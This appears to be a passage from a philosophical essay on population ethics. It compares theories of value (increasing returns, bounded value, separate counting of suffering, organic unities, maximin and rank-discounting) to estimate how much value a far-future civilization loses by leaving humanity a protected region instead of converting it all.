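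Galaxies differ in size, however, and with returns this steep the largest mind might be worth more than all the others together. Nearly all value could then be lost if the preserve were inside the largest mind, but almost none if it were anywhere else. The Milky Way is far from being the largest galaxy, so the loss from protecting humanity would probably be small, unless the builders could have moved the Milky Way's matter to where the largest mind is.

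### Risking everything for the last sliver

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill dismiss theories on which value grows faster than resources as very implausible, and leave a fuller treatment to future work. Their first reason, that such theories violate separability, is weak on its own because concave theories violate it in the same strict sense. Their second is that the theories are "ultra-fanatical", because on these theories it would be worth accepting a high probability of extinction for a chance of settling space only slightly faster.

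The strength of the second reason depends on the elasticity. When value is defined by gambles, L is also the largest risk of extinction worth taking to convert the preserve as well. If policy C loses half of all value, then a 49% risk of losing everything must be worth taking to gain the last ten-thousandth of resources. With k = 2, the largest risk worth taking is only 0.02%. The charge of extreme fanaticism therefore has little force against mild versions of increasing returns, but these versions also barely increase the value lost by keeping the preserve. Versions on which keeping the preserve loses a large share of value also recommend absurd gambles, with risks of extinction up to the size of that share.

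This doesn't refute them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a linear axiology can be combined with a rule against taking fanatical gambles, and people who value giant minds could adopt the same rule. These people might also measure value by the amount of consciousness and deny that gambles are relevant. But they would still have to believe that a universe using 99.99% of its resources is only half as good as one using all of them, which few people would find plausible before hearing an argument for it.

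Linearity is therefore sufficient for a small loss but not necessary. The loss is even smaller on concave theories, and it remains tiny on theories with moderately increasing returns. Even with an exponent of 6,900, the loss can be small if humanity accepts a smaller preserve than policy C offers. Setting aside a single star system would lose about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the total value. As long as value does not jump at exactly full use, some preserve is small enough to lose almost no value, though on the most extreme theories it might be too small for anyone to live in.

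## If value has an upper limit, can harms in the human region outweigh its size?

In the formulas for concave value, the human region had no value but did no harm. A real one would also contain suffering. A total utilitarian can weigh that suffering against an immense sum of goods, but someone who thinks goodness has an upper limit cannot, because once the value of the universe's goods is close to the limit, more goods add almost no value to offset the suffering.

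### Why put a limit on value?

The usual reason for thinking that value has an upper limit is a reluctance to gamble with something already very good. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people with a gamble that has a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of an even better future. Their common-sense intuition is that no future would be good enough to justify the gamble. If value is linear, many futures would be good enough. A civilization spread across all the roughly 10²² reachable star systems could be worth at least 10²² times as much as a utopia around one star, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be better than a guaranteed utopia.

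A limit also resolves the St. Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so anyone who values prizes linearly should pay any price to play. If value has a limit, the later doublings add almost no value, so the game is worth only a modest sum.

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), the online summary of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call the intuition about the utopia mistaken, partly because the bounded theories that would support it have serious problems. They also say the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes to the universe, because distant aliens may contribute so much to the universe's total value that a limit on the total would hardly affect human choices.

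### Counting goods and bads together or apart

A limit on goodness leaves open how to count bad things. Let G be the total amount of goods, such as flourishing lives, and B the total amount of bads, such as lives of suffering. Let f be a function that rises towards a limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods:

- **Joint counting:** subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the function. Value is f(G − B).
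- **Separate counting:** apply the function to goods and bads in turn, then subtract. In the simplest version, value is f(G) − f(B).

The function f is again the bounded curve f(x) = x/(1 + x). One unit of goods is a common-sense utopia around one star, whose value is half the limit of 1. One unit of bads is enough misery to cancel that utopia if nothing else existed, for example a hundred billion people who are as miserable as the utopia's inhabitants are happy.

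Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a world with 5 units of goods and no bads. With this function, joint counting gives the mixed world f(9) = 0.90 and the world without bads f(5) = 0.83, so the mixed world is better. Separate counting gives the mixed world only f(10) − f(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, so the world without bads is about twice as good.

They find separate counting more natural. One attraction is that, unlike joint counting, it does not make torture in one place matter less because there are happy people in another. Under joint counting, if 10²² star systems are full of happy people, adding a star system full of torture lowers the value of the universe by about 10⁻⁴⁴.

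### One star system in 10²²

Suppose that a civilization fills all 10²² star systems and gets everything right except for one part in 10²². The bads then add up to one star system's worth. If a single common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the limit on goods, and bads count in the same way, then this one system is at least halfway to the limit on bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the civilization achieves less than half of the possible value; with the function above, it achieves almost exactly half. Out of global wealth of $400 trillion, one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. (Moorhouse and MacAskill put it at less than a ten-millionth of a cent, apparently writing "cent" for "dollar".)

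So a preserve of one star system could halve the value of the universe if everything in it were bad. No human region is likely to be that bad, but a larger region could do as much harm with a smaller share of bads. Suppose a preserve is about the size of the Milky Way, with 10¹¹ star systems, and 1% of what it contains is bad. It then has 10⁹ units of bads, and f(10⁹) is about 1 − 10⁻⁹. The goods elsewhere are worth almost exactly 1, so counting goods and bads separately leaves a total value of about 10⁻⁹, even though the preserve uses only a hundred-billionth of the resources.

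Under joint counting, the same preserve loses about 10⁻³³ of the value, even if the other 99% of the preserve is worth nothing. The proof that concave value keeps the loss below the preserve's share still roughly applies, because the bads only have the effect of making the preserve slightly larger.

On separate counting, the loss depends on the absolute amount of suffering, so the size of the preserve matters a great deal. If the preserve is a single star system and 1% of it is bad, the loss is about 1% of all value. If 1% of policy C's preserve of some 10¹⁸ star systems is bad, only 10⁻¹⁶ of the value remains. Even the 1% loss is twenty orders of magnitude larger than the single-system preserve's share of resources, but many people would accept it to keep humanity alive.

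### What counts as a bad?

All these figures depend on which unit the theory adds up. In a comment on the summary, a reader called OscarD objected to separate counting because it is unclear whether the unit should be a moment, a whole life or a galaxy. The choice of unit determines whether an ordinary human region contains any bads.

If the unit is a moment, every toothache and every bereavement counts toward B, and happier moments in the same life don't offset it. A galaxy of people with excellent lives might then easily be 1% bad. If the unit is a whole life, only lives that are not worth living count toward B, and a well-run preserve might have very few. If the unit is a galaxy, a human galaxy that is 99% good counts as a good, so the harms within it add nothing to B.

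Whole lives seem the most defensible unit for anyone who thinks that a person's later happiness can make up for earlier pain. People accept such trade-offs for themselves when they have surgery or train for a marathon. But one person's happiness can't make up for another person's misery in the same way, which is a reason to add up good and bad within lives but not across them. On this version, the preserve's inhabitants would have to prevent miserable lives but would not have to abolish pain.

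### When the rest of the universe isn't spotless

The human galaxy is so damaging because the other galaxies are perfect. Suppose the other galaxies already contain 10¹² units of bads, a very low rate of one part in ten billion. The human galaxy's 10⁹ units then lower the value of the universe by only about 10⁻¹⁵ on the same scale, because the disvalue of bads was already close to its limit.

This is less reassuring than it looks. With 10¹² units of bads, the universe was worth only about 10⁻¹² to begin with, so the preserve takes away a thousandth of what was left. If the builders could not have avoided the other bads, then 10⁻¹² was the best achievable value, and the fractional loss, L, is 0.1%. That is a hundred million times the preserve's share of resources. In general, with b units of bads in the preserve and B₀ elsewhere,

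L ≈ b/(1 + B₀ + b),

as long as goods are plentiful and far outnumber bads. When there are many bads, this is simply the preserve's share of all the suffering in the universe. A person who counts separately can therefore accept the small-share argument only if the preserve will contain a small share of the suffering. Its share of the resources is no guide unless suffering is about as common inside as outside.

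Separate counting also undermines the plan to convert the universe to hedonium. Suppose that a fraction e of what a civilization builds turns out bad, however careful it is. With the function above, value is highest when the civilization fills about 1/√e star systems. Beyond that point, each new system's errors subtract more value than its goods add. With an error rate of one in 10²², the best size is 10¹¹ star systems, or a single galaxy. Stopping there achieves nearly all possible value, whereas filling the whole universe achieves half. At an error rate of 1%, the best size is ten star systems. Few engineers could promise an error rate low enough to justify converting 20 billion galaxies. Someone who worries about suffering in the human galaxy for this reason should worry at least as much about the other galaxies.

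### Bads without a limit

So far, bads have had the same limit as goods. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has any limit. They imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a technology that will either make the infernotopia ten times as large or painlessly end civilization before the infernotopia begins.

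If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, using the technology is right only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (The paper gives the 10% as the chance of the painless ending, evidently by mistake.) A limit on bads makes the gamble far too attractive. With the function above, the badness of one star system of torture is 0.50 and that of ten is 0.91, so a 55% chance of the larger hell would be acceptable. If the hell already fills a hundred star systems, it would be right to risk expanding it to a thousand for a chance of just under 1% of ending it. MacAskill and Assadi are surely right that this is too reckless, since each victim suffers just as much however many others there are.

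Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by MacAskill, sets out three options for a theory that limits the total value of goods: bads can have no limit, the same limit, or a higher one. In MacAskill's own theory, the limit applies separately to each type of experience. The table applies the three options to a preserve in which 1% is bad, in a universe with nothing bad elsewhere. A value of 1 is the best possible universe, and 0 is equal in value to an empty universe.

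| How bads count | Value with a human galaxy | Value with one human star system |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly with goods | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Separately, with equal limits | 10⁻⁹ | 0.99 |
| Separately, with a limit on bads ten times as high | −9 | 0.90 |
| Separately, with no limit on bads | −10⁹ | 0.99 |

In the last two rows, the human galaxy makes the whole universe worse than nothing. If bads have no limit, one unit of them cancels all the good a civilization could ever achieve. If their limit is ten times as high as the limit on goods, a ninth of a unit is enough. No amount of hedonium could compensate, because the total value of goods cannot exceed its limit.

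Putting the limit on bads below the limit on goods would avoid this, since the universe would then keep some value however much suffering it contained. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this idea because it implies that repeatedly adding the same mixture of a great many bads and a tiny amount of goods to an empty world would make it worse at first, but would begin to improve it once the bads approached their limit.

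The preserve is a special case of a more general problem. In a section on the division of resources, MacAskill and Assadi consider a future in which groups with different values control different territories. If goodness has a low limit, it may be enough for one group to use its territory well, provided the other groups do not produce bads. If they do, and bads have no limit, the future is probably worse than nothing overall, and how much worse depends on how much of space those groups control. Humanity's region would be one territory among many, and perhaps one of the less harmful ones.

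Removing the limit on bads also makes shares relevant again. At worst, a galaxy-sized preserve could hold 10¹¹ units of bads, while the rest of the universe could hold 10²². A preserve with 1% of its maximum bads therefore does as much expected harm as a 10⁻¹³ chance that the rest of the universe becomes as bad as possible. If a settlement that leaves humanity its own region makes war, threats or sabotage even slightly less likely, it could easily reduce that chance by more than 10⁻¹³. So the preserve can be far worse than a universe guaranteed to contain no bads, and still be the safer choice when there is no such guarantee.

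### Trouble for every method

Joint counting protects the small-share argument almost completely. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection to joint counting is *scale-tipping*. Suppose the universe contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them exactly, so that it is no better than extinction. On joint counting with a low limit, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the universe mostly great, although almost nothing about it would have changed.

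When goods and harms nearly balance, a preserve could give up a large share of value even on joint counting. If goods exceeded harms by exactly one unit, giving up one good star system worth that unit would lose all the value. But the small-share argument assumes that a civilization puts nearly everything outside the preserve to its best use, so goods would exceed harms by about as much as possible. Scale-tipping is therefore a reason to doubt the theory, but it gives little reason to reject the preserve.

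OscarD proposed avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average well-being by a concave function of the number of individuals. Adding one happy star system to countless others would then change neither factor much. The human galaxy would also do little damage, since it would lower the average by only about one part in a hundred billion. MacAskill agreed that this would work and replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a theory of this sort. But he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

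Any theory that has a low limit on goods and none on bads tends to favour extinction in the same way, however it counts them. If the common-sense utopia is close to the limit, then the worst possible use of 10²² star systems is more than 10²² times as bad as the best possible future is good. MacAskill and Assadi infer that humanity's survival has negative expected value if the chance of that worst case is more than one in 10²². Nobody could be confident that the chance is lower. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that extinction might not be preferable if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and be more likely than humans to fill it with suffering. For anyone who accepts the general conclusion, the value lost by setting aside a preserve is a minor issue, because the civilization that would grant it should not exist either.

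Restoring the limit on bads removes this pull, but brings back what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act, which adds one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. With a limit on bads, the trillion lives may count for almost nothing, which would make it better to act. The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ for the human galaxy has the same flaw, since a billion star systems of misery seem nearly harmless only because there is so much misery elsewhere.

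Raising the limit on goods does not help much. For the human galaxy's 10⁹ units of bads to reduce total value by only 1% under separate counting, the halfway point would have to be at about 10¹¹ star systems. The common-sense utopia would then be worth a hundred-billionth of the best possible future, so the theory would no longer fit the intuition that motivated the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general point that a higher limit brings the theory closer to linear value.

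Every version has serious problems. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his own theory is how it treats very bad worlds, and he doubts that any rival does better. The case against the preserve depends on counting goods and harms separately, a low limit on goods, and almost no harms elsewhere in the universe. These conditions could all hold, but a case that needs all three is a weak reason to give up humanity's future.

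### Could humanity forbid severe suffering?

The natural reply is that humans could keep their region by promising to prevent the harms. Shulman and Bostrom wanted safeguards against the mass production of misery for a similar reason. How strict the promise must be depends on the size of the region.

Suppose the rest of the universe contains no bads, goods and bads are counted separately with the same upper limit on each, and the preserve may reduce total value by at most 1%. The preserve can then contain about a hundredth of a unit of bads, or a billion miserable people at any one time.

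| Preserve | Largest fraction of the population that can be miserable |
|---|---|
| One star system | 1 in 100 |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 10¹³ |
| Policy C | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The galaxy's limit is strict because 10¹¹ common-sense utopias have 10²² inhabitants, which makes the limit one in 10¹³. Among the eight billion people alive today, that would be less than a thousandth of a person. If 1% of people would be miserable without the ban, the ban has to prevent all but one in a hundred billion of those cases. No law has ever worked that well, and even the common-sense utopia is supposed to have "minimal" suffering among animals and digital minds, rather than none.

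Some of the work of preventing harm could be done without much loss of freedom. The gravest danger is probably the abuse of digital minds. Estimates in Greaves and MacAskill suggest that digital lives need only about a billionth of the resources that biological lives need. If so, a cruel owner with a billionth of one star's energy could torment as many digital minds as the whole star could support biological ones. Inspectors could look for this in large computing centres and leave people's homes alone, so most citizens would lose only the right to run vast numbers of minds in secret.

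Another modest measure is a right to die. In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, the online summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, a reader doubts that the far future will contain many lives of negative value, because beings who would rather not exist could end their lives. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten altruists. But small children and animals cannot make such a choice, a digital mind may be unable to shut itself off, and people often endure miserable lives out of hope, fear or duty. A right to die would prevent a great deal of misery, but far more than one case in a hundred billion would remain.

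Getting the rest of the way would take much more intrusive methods. The authorities might have to monitor families, force people to accept medical treatment, decide who may have children, or alter people so that they cannot suffer severely. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that future decision-makers might tolerate some suffering to preserve autonomy, and that a society too anxious to avoid moral mistakes could become meddling and paranoid. MacAskill and Assadi describe a larger-scale trade-off, in which a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control and lost diversity. Expected value falls from 99% to 95% of what it could have been, so the added safety isn't worth it.

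Separate counting leaves hardly any room for this kind of trade-off. With 10²² good star systems elsewhere, all the happiness in the human galaxy adds about 10⁻³³ to the value of the universe, while one miserable life subtracts about 10⁻¹¹. So if everyone in the galaxy lost their freedom, and this only made good lives less good, the loss would count for less than one miserable life. That is hard to believe, and it gives the inhabitants a good reason to reject the standard.

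The result is very different if losing freedom is a bad in its own right. Suppose constant surveillance harms each inhabitant a billionth as much as a miserable life would. Across 10²² people, this adds up to a hundred units of bads, enough to destroy 99% of all value. A ban strict enough to satisfy the theory might then do more damage than the suffering it was meant to prevent.

Enforcing the ban from outside would also be difficult. MacAskill and Assadi think a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, because of the distances and because the defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The rules and some means of upholding them would have to be in place before settlers left. AI systems could uphold the rules, since they can copy themselves exactly and check their goals against stored originals. But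 the settlers would be binding their descendants, perhaps for billions of years, to rules written by people who had never lived in another star system.

Accepting a smaller preserve would be much easier than perfecting the ban. In a single star system with a hundred billion people, reducing misery from 1% of lives to 0.01% would cut the loss to about 0.01% of all value, the same share that policy C loses if value is linear. Ten million people would still be miserable at any time. Good medicine, a right to die and inspections of large computers might achieve this without a police state.

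## What if value depends on the pattern of the whole?

So far we have considered only how the human region's own contents affect the value of the universe, through the resources it uses and the misery it may contain. On a holistic theory, the region's relation to everything else matters too. A wrong note can spoil a passage of music even if it lasts half a second and would sound fine in another piece. If universes are valuable in the way music is, the fractional loss, L, could be large even for a tiny preserve full of happy people.

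### Organic unities

G. E. Moore gave the classic account of such wholes in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote in the first chapter that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". His example is the awareness of beauty. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, and that consciousness by itself may have little too, since people are often conscious of dull things. But the consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable. Two bad things may also form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness. Moore called a whole *organic* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

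He insisted that joining a whole never changes what a part is worth. He compared the opposite view to arguing that, because there are two stones, each stone must be two. The parts also don't have to act on each other. Two patches of paint at opposite ends of a picture don't causally affect each other, but the picture's value may still depend on both. So galaxies too far apart to exchange a signal could still belong to one valuable whole.

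In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) distinguished two readings of the principle. On the *holistic* reading, which was Moore's own, the parts keep their values and the whole has an additional value. On the *conditionality* reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts become more or less valuable when they enter the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* gives a formula for the holistic reading. If two parts are worth a and b, and their combination has an additional value c, the total is a + b + c. On the conditionality reading, the total is the same, but c is added to the value of one of the parts.

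Suppose the hedonium galaxies are worth 100, the human region is worth almost nothing, and their combination contributes −5, so the total is 95. One philosopher may say that the combination is bad, a second that hedonium is worth only 95 when there are humans in the universe, and a third that the human region is worth −5 when there is hedonium. If the best universe is worth 100, L is 5% for all three.

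The conditionality reading seems natural when applied to a torturer's pleasure, which it counts as itself bad. It is much less natural to say that a blissful mind is worth less because of people it will never meet. Anyone who thinks that the preserve spoils the universe would therefore do better to follow Moore. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) also supports Moore's reading, arguing that letting the value of the parts vary multiplies values needlessly. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle itself, with Schadenfreude as its main test case.

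If the principle is sound, L depends on c, and the principle sets no limit on c. Even if everybody in the preserve is glad to be alive, c could be negative. Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, borrows Hurka's example, in which adding mediocre paintings to a collection of masterpieces makes the collection worse, although the paintings are not bad. Adding ordinary human lives to a universe of bliss might likewise make it worse. Chappell also suggests that exceptional lives have more effect on the overall shape of a world, and a human life would be exceptionally poor in a universe of bliss.

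An obvious objection is that the mediocre lives harm nobody, since the existence of humans doesn't make hedonium less happy and the humans want to live. Chappell replies that total utilitarians can't consistently raise this objection. They think it regrettable when happy people never come into existence, but people who never exist cannot be harmed, so that regret must also be about the world rather than anyone in it. The case for converting the human region also rests mostly on beings who would otherwise never exist, so its supporters already accept that a universe can be worse without being worse for anyone.

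Chappell concedes that holism leaves many choices open and that adjusting a theory to suit each intuition can look unprincipled. That worry seems justified when the only evidence for a large negative c is a feeling that humans would spoil the pattern.

### Can a universe be judged on its own?

Moore's wholes still have a definite value. The philosopher Larry Temkin raises a more radical doubt in *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014), which contrasts two ways of assessing outcomes. On the *Internal Aspects View*, an outcome's goodness depends only on what it contains and how its contents relate to each other. This allows for organic unities, and each outcome can still have a score. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the considerations that matter can change with the alternative, so an outcome's value can differ depending on what it is compared with.

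Temkin supports the second view with a puzzle about pain. Nearly everyone he has asked would choose a slightly more intense pain over a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone would also rather have sixteen mosquito bites a month for a very long life than fifteen a month plus two years of torture. But a chain of small steps leads from the torture to the extra bite, with the pain at each step slightly milder and much longer than the last. If each step makes things worse and betterness is transitive, the option with the torture must be better. Temkin accepts that these beliefs can't all be true, but he doesn't claim to know which one is false and can't bear to give any of them up.

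We can build a similar chain for the preserve by starting with policy C's ten-thousandth of the universe and halving it repeatedly. After sixty halvings, humanity has a single star system. Each step leaves people slightly less rich and makes room for vast numbers of blissful minds, so someone who cares about both may accept every step. Later steps shrink the preserve to a single town, then a house, then nothing. The same person may well think that the final universe is worse than the first. Temkin would explain this by saying that we compare neighbouring universes in the chain by how much happiness they contain, but compare the first and last by whether humanity survives.

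If he is right, "99.99% as good" is not a fact about policy C, because the gambles that define quantities of value require transitivity. Without transitivity, there may be no single scale on which to measure L. Neither proponents of the small-share argument nor their opponents could then put a number on L, and people would have to compare the preserve with conversion directly, using whatever considerations matter to that choice.

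Temkin also doubts that space and time matter in the same way. He imagines learning that advanced civilizations will exist in our galaxy and three others for the same thousand years, and that there is only emptiness beyond the fourth galaxy. The emptiness does not trouble him, and he would not want our civilization to make significant sacrifices to keep those distant regions habitable. He contrasts this with a case in which four civilizations exist one after another and nothing ever follows them. In other work, he argues that time should sometimes have priority over space. A preserve takes up space but doesn't shorten the history of the universe, so on this view the value lost may be even smaller than the preserve's share of space. But someone who reacts as Temkin does has little reason to convert distant galaxies.

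### One universe under several theories

Most holistic theories in population ethics are more definite than Moore's, since they specify exactly how a being's contribution to a population's value depends on who else is in it. Suppose that one being in 10¹² is human and that there are eight billion humans, so there are 8 × 10²¹ beings in total. Each human has a lifetime welfare of 10, and every other being has a welfare of 100. We can compare this universe with one that has the same number of beings, all with a welfare of 100. Zero welfare counts as zero value.

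Average welfare falls from 100 by about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, so L is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. An egalitarian may want to subtract something for inequality. Tarsney and Thomas describe a theory that uses the *mean difference*, the average gap in welfare between two beings picked at random. Here the mean difference is only 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, because a random pair almost never includes a human, so the gap is almost always zero. The theory multiplies the mean difference by a constant and subtracts the result from average welfare. The constant has to be below one half, because otherwise making a well-off person happier could make the world worse. With that limit, subtracting for inequality at most doubles the loss.

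Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that it might be a moral catastrophe if some people lived short natural lives beside others with wonderful enhanced ones. Such a divide barely changes the mean difference when one group is so small. But for an egalitarian who compared groups, and gave humans and digital minds equal weight regardless of their numbers, the average would fall from 100 to 55.

Another theory in Tarsney and Thomas applies a concave curve to each being's welfare, averages the results, and converts the average back into welfare. A curve that bends more sharply gives more weight to the badly off. With a logarithm, L is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹². For a loss of even 6%, the curve must bend as sharply as −1/w¹², where w is welfare. With that curve, a small gain for a human with welfare 10 counts ten trillion times as much as the same gain for a mind with welfare 100, a weighting that hardly any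 egalitarian would accept.

Rules that focus on the worst off go further. Under *maximin*, which counts only the worst off, the universe has a value of 10 instead of 100, a loss of 90%. One person in a hut would reduce its value as much as two million galaxies of equally badly off people.

People sometimes judge a whole mainly by its extremes. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which Chappell discusses, subjects held a hand in very cold water for sixty seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Their judgements depended largely on the worst moment and the last one, and hardly at all on duration. Kahneman and his colleagues regard this as a mistake, but Chappell disagrees.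 Even these subjects, however, gave some weight to the last moment, whereas maximin considers only the worst.

*Rank-discounted utilitarianism* is a compromise between maximin and adding everyone up. In a version by the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, which Tarsney and Thomas simplify, one lines up all beings from the worst off to the best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

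V = βX₁ + β²X₂ + β³X₃ + …

X₁ is the welfare of the worst-off being, X₂ that of the second worst off, and so on. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1 − 10⁻⁹, the weights fall so slowly that the being in place 700 million still counts about half as much as the first. But the humans fill the first eight billion places, which leaves all the hedonium minds together with only 0.03% of the total weight. The universe is worth 10.03 on a scale where 100 means everyone is at 100, so L is about 90%, as with maximin.

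For n humans, L = 0.9 × (1 − βⁿ). The loss depends on the number of people, not their fraction of the population. It would be about 0.9% for a preserve of ten million people and about 0.09% for one of a million. So a smaller preserve reduces the loss for a rank-discounter, but not for a follower of maximin. A longer-lasting preserve increases it, because every new person takes another heavily weighted rank. If β is 1 − 10⁻¹², the loss for eight billion people is only 0.7%. If the population stays at eight billion for a million years and people live for eighty, the preserve will have held 10¹⁴ people, and the loss is again 90%.

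| Theory | Fractional loss (L) with eight billion humans |
|---|---|
| Average welfare | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Average minus inequality, at the highest weight | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Average with a logarithmic curve | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Average with the curve −1/w¹² | 6% |
| Rank-discounted, β = 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 90% |
| The same, with a millionth added to every weight | 10⁻⁷ |
| Maximin | 90% |

The result is fragile. In the last rank-discounted row, every being gets an extra weight of one millionth, so nobody's weight shrinks to nothing, and the hedonium minds outweigh the humans because there are so many of them. The large loss therefore depends on the view that the welfare of someone far enough along the ranking counts for practically nothing.

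That conviction has odd results. Tarsney and Thomas compare adding two people with welfare 99 to adding one with 98 and one with 1,000. Rank-discounting favours the first pair if enough people already exist at 100 (about 28 billion when β is 1 − 10⁻⁹), so one unit of welfare near the bottom outweighs 900 at the top. In some circumstances, adding one excellent life just below the best existing level makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives can make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and find it crazy.

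The results under both rules also depend on the hedonium working perfectly. If one of the 8 × 10²¹ digital minds malfunctions and has a welfare of 5, maximin puts the universe's value at 5 with or without humans at 10. Rank-discounting is less sensitive to a single failure, but a failure rate of one in 10¹² would produce eight billion defective minds. If their welfare were 10, the same as the humans', the universe would be worth 10.03 without the humans, and adding the humans would lower that by 0.3%.

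### People who already exist

So far, the comparison has been with a universe in which everyone is at 100. Nobody can choose that universe, because eight billion people are alive today. If an AI kills them all and converts their planet, their lives will still be part of the universe's history, but they will have been shorter and probably worse.

Suppose that people now living will have a lifetime welfare of 10 if the AI protects them and 3 if it kills them. The table adds a third possibility, in which they also have eight billion children at 10. (Counting earlier generations as well would bring in many wretched lives that nobody can now improve.)

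| Outcome | Average: shortfall from 100 | Maximin | Rank-discounted, β = 1 − 10⁻⁹ | Rank-discounted, β = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is killed and Earth is converted | 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 | 3.03 | 46.6 |
| People now living are protected, with no births | 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 | 10.03 | 50.4 |
| They are protected and have children | 18 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 | 10.00 | 28.2 |

On all four measures, protecting the living is better than killing them. Even an average utilitarian should agree, because a few more minds at 100 cannot raise an average that is already almost 100, while eight billion early deaths lower it slightly. With these numbers, the average view favours a preserve for the living if it displaces less than about 7% of the possible hedonium minds. A total utilitarian would accept no such trade and is less protective of existing people than a follower of maximin.

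New people, by contrast, have no welfare to lose if they never exist, and adding them puts more lives at the bottom of the distribution. A second generation reduces the value of the universe by 44% if β is 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, but by only 0.3% if β is 1 − 10⁻⁹, because their parents already have nearly all the weight. Under maximin, the children make no difference to value if each of them does at least as well as the worst-off person now alive, but some of eight billion children probably won't.

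So the loss comes from letting humanity continue, and these theories favour an AI that cares for everyone alive, discourages births and converts the Earth after the last person dies. Few defenders of humanity would be content with that. Making future human lives as good as the others would avoid this result, since none of these theories counts adding people at a welfare level of 100 as a loss.

The protection is not entirely secure either. Death makes people worse off only if their lives would otherwise have contained more good. An AI that gave everyone a short burst of superhuman bliss before killing them might leave their lifetime welfare higher than an ordinary long life would, and maximin would then imply that killing them is better. But if more resources would make the unhappiest living person even slightly happier, maximin would justify using any number of galaxies to do so. Policy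 C could then give existing people too little.

### Value as a product

A different kind of holism concerns the features of a whole society. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones might then be nearly worthless because it has so little diversity. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose well-being may be closer to the median than to that of people without such a problem.

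In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible one, has a value of about 0.48. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of 0.08, a sixth of the best feasible value, even though its factors average 0.78.

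A human region that does badly on one factor reduces the product much less than the same flaw would if it were spread across the whole universe. Suppose that each factor is an average across all resources and that the preserve, which uses a share s of them, scores zero on all five. Each factor then falls from 1 to 1 − s, and the product falls to (1 − s)⁵. Policy C therefore loses 0.05% of the value, five times its share of resources.

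A local flaw lowers a global factor much more if the factor depends on extremes. If equality is the ratio of the lowest welfare to the highest, humans with a welfare of 10 reduce it from 1 to 0.1, and the product falls by 90%. If one factor is 1 when nobody owns another person and 0 otherwise, a single slave anywhere reduces the value of the universe to zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list what is catastrophic about the present world according to various moral views, and in each case the catastrophe lies in the scale of the wrong. On religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases each year, opponents of abortion to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and environmentalists to widespread species loss. An opponent of abortion would think a world with one abortion a year contained a grave wrong,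 but would hardly call that world ruined. Similarly, chronic pain lowers the quality of a life because it is there every day. One minute of toothache in eighty years would hardly matter, yet its share of the life is about one in 42 million, hundreds of times the Milky Way's share of the reachable galaxies.

A single event can affect a global factor in another way, if everything that comes later is related to it. Legitimacy might be such a factor. A civilization that began by killing eight billion people holds all its galaxies as a result of that crime. If rightful origins matter to the value of a whole, this flaw is much worse than having a region where people live less than perfect lives, and only full conversion has it.

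### Brittle and tolerant holism

Some people value the cosmos as a single ordered thing. Sapontzis, in *Holism*, quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they tend to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". Leopold was writing about land, but one could extend his standard to galaxies. Others might want a cosmos with no cruelty or injustice anywhere in it. A small exempt region could then make the whole less valuable.

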